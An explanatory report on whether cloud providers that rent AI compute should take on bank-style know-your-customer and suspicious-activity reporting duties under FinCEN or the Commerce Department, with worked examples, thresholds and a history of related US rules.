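# Applying the Bank Secrecy Act and FinCEN to cloud computing providers

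## What the Bank Secrecy Act requires of banks, and why cloud providers are compared with them

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 United States law, requires banks and certain other businesses to keep records about their customers and report some of their transactions to the Treasury. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the Act, receives the reports and can impose penalties. In recent years, researchers, companies and officials have discussed whether firms that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) should have similar duties. One proposal would bring those firms under the Act itself, with FinCEN in charge. Another would create similar duties but have them administered by the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls. Critics of both proposals think bank-style reporting is a poor fit for computing.

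Congress has added to the Act several times. According to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, the first regulations supported investigations of tax evasion and money laundering, and investigators of drug crime and terrorist finance later came to use the required records too. According to FinCEN (2026), in a proposal to reform the rules on compliance programmes, a 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for those programmes, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the programmes mandatory and added customer identification. FinCEN has since added rules on customer due diligence.

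### A bank's duties

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, along with a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Americans must give a taxpayer number, though foreigners may give a passport number instead. These requirements appear in the August 2026 version of eCFR's *Programs*, part of the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations. Within a reasonable time after opening the account, the bank must also verify the customer's identity well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can use documents, such as a driver's licence or articles of incorporation, or other means, such as a credit bureau's records or a reference from another bank. The bank's procedures should set out when to refuse an account, close it or report the customer if the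 bank cannot form that belief. The bank must also compare customers with any official list of suspected terrorists designated by the Treasury for this purpose, and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

This work is part of what people in banking call know-your-customer (KYC), the duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.

Ownership needs a separate rule because a company can open an account in its own name without revealing its owners. Before the current rule, banks did not have to identify those owners, and FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) justified the change by explaining that criminals and kleptocrats could use this gap to access the financial system anonymously. The rule requires banks to identify each "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately owns or controls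 the company. Under the two tests in FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the beneficial owners are every individual who owns at least 25% of the company's equity, directly or through other companies, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners.

A bank must add together a person's indirect holdings in a customer to decide whether that person reaches the 25% threshold. In FinCEN's example, Allan owns 30% of the customer through one company. Betty owns 20% through the same company and 16⅔% through a second, for a total of 36⅔%. Carl and Diane own 16⅔% each. The bank must identify Allan and Betty but does not have to identify Carl or Diane. If a company has five equal owners, none of them reaches the threshold, and the bank has to identify only the person who runs the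 company.

The check is also limited. A bank verifies Betty's identity, for which a photocopy of her identity document will do, but it may take the customer's word that she is an owner unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the claim. The National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* also distinguishes between verifying identity and verifying ownership. There is little official data to check the customer's claim against. The National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* reports that a rule in effect since August 14, 2026 permanently exempts companies formed in the United States from a separate duty to report their owners to FinCEN, and that FinCEN intends to delete the ownership data these companies had already filed.

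FinCEN has also loosened banks' own checks on who owns a company. Since February 2026, a bank has had to identify a company's owners only when the company opens its first account, when doubts arise later, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. Before that, it had to identify them again for every new account. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal to make this relief permanent, with comments due by January 19, 2027. Meanwhile, the 2016 rule remains in force with the relief.

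Besides establishing identity and ownership, the bank must understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, draw up a risk profile of the customer and keep both up to date. "Risk-based" in these rules means that the bank decides how much scrutiny a customer deserves and must be able to defend the decision to an examiner. The profile gives the bank a baseline for judging the customer's later behaviour. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual that the federal bank regulators issue jointly through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), gives the example of a cheque-cashing shop, which normally withdraws banknotes to pay its customers. A shop that deposits large sums in banknotes is unusual even if it has always done so, because the bank should compare it with other cheque-cashing shops.

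A small bank may monitor accounts by having staff read daily or monthly lists of large cash movements, wire transfers and sudden changes in balance. A large bank usually runs software that applies fixed rules to every transaction, or that compares each account with its own history and with a peer group. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and directs examiners to assess the quality of the bank's procedures.

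These requirements lead to two kinds of report. Banks must file the first, the currency transaction report (CTR), whether or not they suspect wrongdoing. According to *Reporting and Recordkeeping*, the National Credit Union Administration's guide to the same rules for credit unions, an institution must file a CTR within 15 days if a person pays in more than $10,000 in cash in one day, or takes out more than that amount. Deposits at different branches count together if the bank knows they belong to the same person. A bank may exempt certain customers, including government agencies, listed companies and some businesses that regularly handle cash.

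People may split a sum into smaller ones to stay under a fixed threshold, which is called structuring. In joint answers to banks' questions in October 2025, the Federal Reserve and other agencies wrote that a bank's programme should detect and report structuring, whatever the size of the individual transactions.

The suspicious-activity report (SAR) depends on judgment. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the rule as it stood in August 2026, a bank must file one when a transaction, or several together, come to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

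- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from or who owns it.
- The customer has arranged the transaction to evade the BSA.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The last ground is important for the comparison with computing because it does not require the bank to name an offence. FFIEC states that banks have no duty to investigate or confirm the underlying crime, which is a job for the police. The bank regulators' own rules also require a bank to report crimes by its insiders at any amount, and other crimes of $25,000 or more even if it has no suspect.

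The bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, it must also call the police immediately. Neither the bank nor its employees may reveal that a SAR exists, including to the customer, and a bank that receives a subpoena for one must refuse and inform FinCEN. Federal law protects the bank from liability to anyone for making the report or for not telling the customer about it, even if its contract with the customer forbids such reports. This protection also covers voluntary reports below the $5,000 threshold.

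A bank's remaining duties are to keep records and maintain a compliance programme. It must keep each SAR and its supporting documents for five years, and must record funds transfers of $3,000 or more. The FDIC describes the general aim of these records as allowing an investigator to reconstruct what happened in an account. Even a bank with no suspicious customers must have a compliance programme with internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and the due-diligence procedures already described.

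These figures may change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September that the administration was moving to relax transaction reporting (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). On November 6, FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on smaller cross-border payments (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). A proposal to extend the Act to a new industry would go against this trend.

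### FinCEN's three roles

FinCEN writes and enforces the rules. Congress gave this power to the Secretary of the Treasury, who has delegated it to FinCEN's director. FinCEN is also the American "financial intelligence unit". *Escalation and Suspicious Activity Decisions*, Open Exam Prep's study guide for compliance staff, uses this term for the national office to which banks report suspicious activity.

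The regulation provides for FinCEN "or its delegatees" to carry out examinations, and the delegates do most of the routine work for banks. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration check BSA compliance when they examine the institutions they supervise. In its April 2026 proposal, FinCEN sought a larger role in supervision and enforcement, in coordination with those regulators. A cloud company has no banking regulator whose examiners could take on these examinations.

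### One report, from alert to search

In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop tells its bank to expect card payments and a little cash. Some months later, it starts depositing between $9,000 and $9,500 in cash every other day. No single deposit requires a CTR, but the pattern triggers an alert because the bank's software has a rule for repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, a range FFIEC gives as an example.

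FFIEC counts the 30 days from when the bank has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious, not from the alert, because an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger an alert. An analyst compares the shop's deposits with what the owner said to expect, looks the business up online, and writes a recommendation. A compliance officer or a committee then decides whether to file. FFIEC regards this decision as inherently subjective, and tells examiners not to criticise a bank with a sound process for failing to file, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

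The bank fills in FinCEN's electronic form. It must complete certain fields, though it may tick "unknown", and it classifies the suspected activity using a set of boxes. The most important part is the narrative, where the analyst explains why the deposits look wrong. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of up to one megabyte. It submits the form through FinCEN's filing system and tells its board, but not the shop's owner, that it has filed.

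The report goes into a database with all the others. It may go unread until an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Drug Enforcement Administration or a state police force becomes interested in the account owner for another reason and runs a search. The FDIC instructed its examiners to search an older version of the database using a name, a nine-digit taxpayer number and a range of dates. The number matters more than the name because people spell names in different ways. If the search turns up the report, the agent can ask the bank for the supporting documents without a subpoena. The agency may also ask the bank in writing to keep the account open so as not to alert the owner, but the bank decides whether to do so.

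### What a compute provider sells

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) defines compute as the computational power and infrastructure needed to train and run AI models, and a compute provider as an entity that gives others access to it. The provider is usually a cloud company. The customer opens an account, chooses how many machines with AI chips it wants, and pays for the hours it uses them. In the most basic form of this business, which regulators call infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider rents out servers, storage and network connections, and the customer installs and runs its own software on them. IaaS does not include access to a finished chatbot over the internet.

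A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The developer's software passes data through the model in batches, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, so as to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips at once. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

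total FLOP = number of chips × running time in seconds × operations per second that each chip sustains

If 10,000 chips run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) in total. The first two quantities appear on the customer's bill, and the provider can estimate the third from the type of chip. Egan and Heim chose total operations as the threshold for their scheme because providers already count chip-hours for billing. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, also uses compute, but their scheme does not cover it.

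### Why the comparison suggests itself

Customers reach the payment system through banks, so a launderer with a large sum generally has to get past one. Egan and Heim see cloud companies in a similar position. They cite an estimate that the compute used in training grew by a factor of 55 million after 2010, which made it impractical for most developers to have their own data centres. Developers can rent machines from a fairly small number of private firms, mostly American. These firms have an account for every customer and record how much each one uses. They can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has gone abroad.

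People in this debate worry about two main kinds of misuse. The first is evasion of export controls. When Egan and Heim wrote, US rules restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but not their use through the cloud, so a Chinese customer could rent chips it could not buy. The second is the use of AI models, which might help their owners mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons. Cloud accounts are also misused in more familiar ways. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told GZERO Media (2024) that Russian cybercriminals and Chinese spies use American cloud services for their operations.

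Like a bank customer who structures transactions, a developer could avoid being reported by dividing a training run among several providers so that none of them saw a total above the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government against evasion. The comparison with banks is weaker when a large technology company trains models in its own data centres, because there is no outside provider to file a report. The law would have to make the company report on itself, a possibility that Egan and Heim raise but leave for further study.

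The main difference is that money laundering is a crime with a legal definition, while most large training runs are lawful.

The BSA does not currently require cloud providers to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on AI computing. Its reporting duties apply to a "financial institution", which the June 2026 text of eCFR's *General Provisions* defines to include banks, securities brokers, money services businesses, casinos, card clubs, mutual funds, telegraph companies and several others, but not cloud providers. Under the same text, a firm that only supplies a money transmitter with communication or network access services does not count as one itself, so a cloud company does not come under the Act merely because payment firms run on its servers. Cloud providers are also absent from the eleven kinds of business in FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, which include insurers and dealers in jewels.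 Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that American cloud companies did not have to verify who their customers were before giving them access to advanced AI compute. The Commerce Department took up customer identification, a step that comes before reporting, when it proposed rules for the industry in January 2024.

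## The case for placing cloud providers under FinCEN

Many people have proposed bank-style rules for cloud providers, but nobody appears to have published a proposal to put FinCEN in charge of such rules. The writers who borrow most from the banking rules would give the job to someone else. Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department to run their scheme, and list FinCEN among the bodies it should consult. *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* (Matsakis, 2023) reported on a plan to make cloud companies disclose any customer who bought computing power beyond a threshold. Matsakis compared this with banks' reports of cash transactions above $10,000, but the Commerce Department was to write the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers report suspicious activity to "oversight bodies". *Closing the Remote Access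 Loop*, written for Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says providers should report to unspecified "federal authorities".

The case for FinCEN is therefore reconstructed from arguments made for other purposes. The Bank Secrecy Act already contains many of the mechanisms that a compute scheme would need, and FinCEN already holds financial reports that the government could check compute customers against.

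### Machinery that already exists

Cloud contracts contain confidentiality clauses, and a provider that told the government about a customer might break one. If the Act covered cloud providers, they would have the same protection from liability as banks and the same duty to keep reports secret.

Egan and Heim's scheme would also require providers to compare records to catch split training runs, but providers are competitors, and antitrust law may restrict what they can tell one another. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance or a new statute to resolve this. Banks already have ways to share information. *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a notice from FinCEN and the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), encourages banks to consider filing joint SARs on suspicious activity that involves more than one of them. According to TechRadar's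 *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing cyber scam reports* (2026), FinCEN is also pressing institutions to volunteer more information under the USA PATRIOT Act.

Other parts of Egan and Heim's plan have counterparts in banking. They suggest rewards for employees who expose violations at compute providers, and Congress increased the rewards for money-laundering whistleblowers in December 2022. They also want governments to share information about risky compute customers. FinCEN already works with its foreign counterparts through the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units that had 166 members when Egan and Heim wrote.

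FinCEN can collect reports on a new topic without redesigning the SAR form. It publishes an alert with a list of warning signs and a key term, and banks type that term into a note field and the narrative. FinCEN's list of key terms, last updated in July 2026, includes terms for student-aid fraud and fuel smuggling.

The 2023 notice from FinCEN and BIS is the closest precedent for compute. It gave banks a key term for reporting suspected evasion of export controls, and listed AI chips and graphics processing units among the goods to watch. Several of its warning signs would also apply to cloud customers: the company has little or no web presence, refuses to give details of its owners or its intended use, or is buying something that does not fit its line of business. Others concern shipping routes and consignees, and would not help with cloud rentals because no goods are shipped.

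At present, though, a cloud provider cannot use most of this system. The protection for voluntary SARs covers only businesses that the Act defines as financial institutions, so the Treasury or Congress would first have to extend that definition. Any US business must already report cash receipts of more than $10,000 to FinCEN and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 8300, and may voluntarily use the same form to report a smaller suspicious payment. But few customers are likely to pay for a training run in cash, so the form would probably rarely apply to cloud providers.

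### The duties translated

Egan and Heim listed possible requirements for compute providers, based on the banking rules. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes what information providers already collect and what they would have to start asking for. The table combines these two sources with the duties of banks.

| Bank duty | Compute equivalent | What the provider already knows | What it would have to collect |
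|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Identify any customer that orders compute above a threshold | Name, address and other basic account details | Proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, with a check against official registries |
| Identify the beneficial owners | Apply the same tests of ownership and control | Probably little | Each owner's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number |
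| Understand the purpose of the account | Record what the customer wants the compute for | Number and type of chips, and how the customer wants them connected | A statement of purpose, and the details of anyone to whom the customer will re-rent the chips |
| Monitor transactions | Compare actual use with the stated purpose | Chip-hours and broad patterns of use | The customer's explanation when the pattern changes |
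| File a CTR on large cash transactions | File an automatic report when usage passes a set number of FLOP | Chip-hours and chip type, which together give an estimate of the total | Expected size and dates of the run, details of the model, and the customer's security practices |
| File a SAR | Report a customer who fits a high-risk profile or whose use has no evident explanation | Unusual orders and the internet addresses from which the customer connects | Source of funding, and ties to countries of concern |
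| Watch for structuring | Link accounts that belong to one customer, and runs split among providers | Its own accounts, which it probably checks already for customers evading its terms | Information from competing providers |
| Keep records | Keep records of large amounts of compute supplied or refused | Bills and usage logs | Identity documents, and the reasons for each refusal |

The automatic report is the easiest of these duties to transfer, because the provider could prepare it from billing records without looking at the customer's code or data. The idea comes from the plan that Matsakis described and from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have applied to foreign customers training large models. Egan and Heim instead proposed that customers who reach the threshold must pass identity checks, and that providers report only high-risk customers to the government.

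Cloud providers would also file far fewer of these reports than financial institutions file CTRs. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at about the level of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that they estimated cost $50 million to train. They expected this threshold to cover only a handful of models at the time. They also expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so the number of reports would grow unless the government kept raising the threshold.

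Providers would find suspicious-activity reports more demanding. A provider may be unable to check a customer's stated purpose, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed to prevent them from seeing the customer's data at all. Allison and Triolo expect providers to rely on customers for information about safety testing and past security breaches. Banks have a similar difficulty checking who owns a corporate customer, and they are usually allowed to take the customer's word for it.

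### The argument from payment data

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer uses but may have little idea where the money comes from. The customer's bank can see money arriving and then going to a cloud company, but not what the customer does with the machines. The best reason for choosing FinCEN over another agency is that it could compare reports from both. Egan and Heim treat an unclear source of funding as a high-risk sign and suggest that the customer might have to explain it or lose access. The provider would have trouble testing that explanation, but a bank might already have filed a report with FinCEN that contradicts it.

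FinCEN faces the same problem with investment scams. In TechRadar's example, a brokerage sees a customer cash in a retirement account, a bank sees a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange sees the customer buy a digital currency and send it elsewhere. None of them can tell from its own records that a scammer is behind all three transactions. A compute provider could contribute another partial view.

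FinCEN keeps SARs and CTRs in a central repository, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*. It can analyse them in bulk instead of waiting for an investigator to search for a name. *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement* (Caballero, 2026) describes a December 2025 operation in which FinCEN analysed more than a million CTRs and about 87,000 SARs to find suspect money services businesses near the Mexican border. FinCEN targeted more than 100 of them, opened six investigations, referred dozens of businesses to the IRS for examination and sent more than 50 compliance letters to businesses that might be breaking the rules. The operation does not show whether FinCEN's systems could do the same with compute reports.

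FinCEN receives reports about only some payments, so it would not see all the money going to cloud companies. A $5 million bank transfer to a cloud company does not produce a currency transaction report, which covers only cash, and it produces a suspicious activity report only if the bank finds something wrong with it. Otherwise the details stay in the bank's own records. Some customers may also make no payment that a bank could report, because cloud companies subsidise AI developers with computing credits, as Allison and Triolo note.

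FinCEN can also hold two related reports without anyone having connected them. It counted $12.7 billion in suspected scam transactions from 33,904 filings, but TechRadar warns that the total may be too high because different institutions often reported the same transaction.

One case suggests that simpler checks might catch many of the customers of concern. An article in Issues in Science and Technology cites Shenzhen University, which is linked to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters learned of this from Chinese procurement documents. If the university opened the account in its own name, an identity check would have been enough to raise questions, without bank records. Payment data would be most useful against a customer who hides behind a shell company and whose transactions have already made a bank suspicious, but it would add little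 against a well-funded customer with clean accounts.

### A report on an invented customer

Suppose Harrow Lane Research, an invented company formed in Delaware six weeks ago, asks a cloud provider for 4,000 AI chips for 90 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the order would cost about $17 million. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually have to negotiate orders of that size with a sales team, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions. For comparison, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

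Suppose also that the law applies the banks' deadlines to compute providers and sets the automatic threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole rental amounts to:

4,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The running total passes the threshold on day 73. If the provider has 15 days to file, as banks do for a CTR, the automatic report is due on day 88, two days before the rental ends. Egan and Heim's proposed internal warnings, at 50% and 80% of the threshold, would alert the provider on days 37 and 58. Basing the report on the order would be better, because the provider can estimate the total as soon as the customer signs. The report would then be due on day 15. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department similarly asked for the expected size and start date of a run.

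A suspicious-activity report (SAR) can be due before a customer reaches the threshold. Harrow Lane's one-page website describes a property consultancy. Five shareholders own 20% each, so under the banks' ownership rule the provider has to identify only the manager. The deposit comes from a trading firm in another country. When the sales team asks about funding, the manager mentions private investors but declines to name them. FinCEN and BIS warn that no single sign is necessarily evidence of wrongdoing, but this case has several. On day 10, a compliance officer reviews the file and concludes that the activity is suspicious. The provider must file the SAR within 30 days, by day 40.

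Using the existing form, the provider would submit:

- The names, addresses and identification numbers of Harrow Lane and its manager, and the name of the trading firm.
- A key term for suspicious use of compute, which FinCEN would first have to create.
- The internet addresses from which the customer connects, in the form's fields for technical indicators.
- A narrative that sets out the size of the order, the stated purpose, the route of the payment, the questions the sales team asked and the answers it got.
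- A spreadsheet of daily chip-hours, if the rental has begun.

The report goes into FinCEN's database. Suppose a bank had filed its own SAR on the trading firm two months earlier, after the firm received large transfers from an electronics dealer and could not produce invoices. The bank did not know about the chips, and the cloud provider did not know about the dealer. A search for the trading firm brings up both reports. A BIS agent already investigating the dealer can then ask the bank and the provider for their supporting documents.

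If the bank had filed nothing, the agent would have only the provider's report. Harrow Lane might also be a legitimate start-up whose investors value their privacy, in which case the report would stay in the database and the company would never learn of it. Either way, filing a SAR would not stop the training run. Egan and Heim want the government to be able to order a provider to pause or cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which would require a separate legal power.

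### Regulator, recipient or adviser

FinCEN's role in such a scheme could be large or small. As full regulator, it would write the rules for cloud providers, receive their reports, arrange examinations and impose penalties. This would bring providers under the Act's full system of regulation, but it is also the slowest and most contentious option. FinCEN has delayed rules even for investment advisers, who are much closer to banking than cloud companies are. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to temporarily exempt investment advisers from new BSA requirements* (2025), advisers were to start running compliance programmes, reporting suspicious activity and keeping records on January 1, 2026. FinCEN postponed this to 2028 and said it would propose new rules before then. To regulate cloud providers, it would also have to find examiners who understood data centres.

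FinCEN could instead only receive the reports, while the Commerce Department wrote the rules and examined the providers. FinCEN already works this way with BIS, which uses SARs to investigate export control violations, according to FinCEN (2023). In the border operation, FinCEN similarly analysed the reports while the IRS carried out examinations. The Treasury was also involved in the November 2026 chip rule, which BIS described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). With FinCEN receiving the reports, the government could still match compute customers with bank reports. Congress would probably have to write new protections for the providers that filed, since the Act's protection covers only financial institutions.

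Adviser is the smallest of the three roles and the only one with published support, from Egan and Heim. FinCEN would use its expertise in areas such as hidden ownership and structuring to help the Commerce Department, but would not receive the providers' reports. The government would lose less from this than it might seem, because BIS already uses bank SARs in its investigations. A Commerce unit with its own list of large compute customers could look up each one in FinCEN's database. That would be slower than matching every report automatically, but it might be enough if only a few customers pass the threshold.

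## The case for copying the bank duties but keeping them at the Commerce Department

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme that the Commerce Department would run. Commerce has since taken some steps in this direction. It proposed a rule on customer identification in 2024, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule that requires foreign data centres to look into who their customers are.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

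The full checks would apply only to customers above the compute threshold, which government and industry would review regularly. Better algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. The government could raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a leading developer or about as much. But developers also use compute for experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may use two to four times as much as the training run alone. A provider's records could therefore show 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴.

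The provider would check a customer's identity and ownership before the customer reached the threshold. Egan and Heim think customers could supply most of the information easily, since they have already given it to their banks. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

The provider would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government, and report any match. Egan and Heim suggest several signs that the profiles could include:

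- The customer is on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods.
- Its owners, board or managers have strong ties to a country of concern, or large amounts of its data go to or come from one.
- It comes from a country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In August 2023 the list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.
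- It wants much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

These profiles would leave a provider with less discretion than a bank, which has to decide for itself what looks suspicious. A provider could check some of the signs just by looking up a name on a list, though it would still have to judge what counts as "significant ties" to a country. Under the last sign, providers would probably report leading American developers too, since each new generation of models tends to need more compute.

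In July 2023, a bill in Congress proposed to stop American companies from giving China remote access to export-controlled chips. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban because they think American cloud companies would lose business and Chinese customers would turn to Chinese or other non-American suppliers. They would instead require a licence to supply compute above the threshold to anyone on the Entity List, and use the reports to decide whether further limits were necessary. They accept that the scheme would miss some dangerous models, including small specialised ones that could help design biochemical weapons.

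The main lesson Egan and Heim draw from banking is about enforcement. Banks largely ignored the BSA's reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston in 1985, so they want the new unit to coach providers but also to show early that it will impose substantial penalties. Providers could catch customers who split their orders between providers by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Shell companies would remain a problem, but so few customers would be above the threshold that officials could investigate some of them directly.

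Complying with the banking rules is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to be much less burdensome because it would affect a small number of customers at a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

The paper proposes that the new Commerce unit draw on the expertise of FinCEN, BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and work with the Defense and State Departments, but it never compares FinCEN with Commerce as the regulator. The plan implies two reasons for choosing Commerce. The scheme is meant to support export controls, which Commerce already runs, and a 2021 executive order had already directed Commerce to write identification rules for cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted to build on that order, with light checks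 for all cloud customers and full ones above the threshold. They concede that the president would probably have to grant further authority before the scheme could cover companies that train models on their own machines.

### Microsoft's proposal and the roles of a provider

Microsoft, which such rules would cover, had made a similar proposal in May 2023. Its report *Governing AI* extended the banking term to "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. Developers of the most powerful models would have to use licensed data centres. Companies that sold access to those models would have to know their customers, at least for sensitive uses, and labels would help the public recognise AI-generated content. Microsoft wanted a new government agency to administer the licences, so its proposal supports the case for the duties but not for keeping them at Commerce. Egan and Heim welcome Microsoft's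 support but warn that, because providers know so much more about the technology, the government would need outside experts to avoid capture by the industry.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and others, 2024) describes four roles for compute providers. As securers, they protect models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they store information about large customers for the government. They can also verify what a customer is doing, such as whether it is training a large model, and enforce the rules by limiting or ending its access. The paper's case study is President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which it treats as the start of a record-keeping system to which the government could later add verification and enforcement.

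### The orders of 2021 and 2023 and the proposed rule of 2024

President Trump signed the order on cloud customers, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could identify them. The order instructed Commerce to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records on them. It also allowed Commerce to prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries. The order called these restrictions "special measures", the term the USA PATRIOT Act uses for the Treasury's powers against foreign banks and countries involved in money laundering.

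The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The order therefore needed no new law, but it covered only foreign customers.

Biden's order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, added a second duty by directing Commerce to propose that providers report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose a different definition, the rule would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a very large, tightly connected cluster in a single data centre. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a customer would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days to reach that figure. The order also used a separate law, the Defense Production Act, to make American developers report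 on their own largest training runs.

Commerce combined the two duties in a proposed rule published on January 29, 2024. A provider would have had to check whether each new customer and each of its beneficial owners was foreign. For foreign customers, it would have had to collect and verify a name and address, the source of payment, contact details and the internet addresses used to manage the account. The test for beneficial owners was close to the one for banks. American providers would also have had to certify their identification programmes to Commerce every year and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services ran the same checks.

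The AI report was due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. Answers to follow-up questions from Commerce were also due within 15 days. A provider had to file the report even if it did not suspect the customer of anything, so the report resembled a bank's currency transaction report more than a SAR. The Emergency Powers Act set the penalties. The maximum civil penalty was twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever was larger. The fixed sum was originally $250,000 and has since been raised for inflation. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

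The comment period ended on April 29, 2024, after objections from the industry, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and with it the instruction to collect reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce was still under instruction to write identification rules for cloud companies.

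### The November 2026 rule

BIS approached the problem through chip exports. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces a gap in BIS's earlier rules to October 2023. That month, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not expressly say whether this included renting out their computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia rented computing power to Chinese customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

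BIS began writing customer checks into its export conditions before it dealt with this gap. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed some chip sales to China on several conditions, including that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The rule on rented computing took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo,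 such as China.

TPP measures how fast a chip can work. It is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is close to the estimate of 750 chips that The Vanguard USA cites. The BIS threshold covers the capacity available to restricted companies at one time, whereas Egan and Heim's covers total use. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 760 chips would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the BIS rule applies to much smaller projects than Egan and Heim had in mind.

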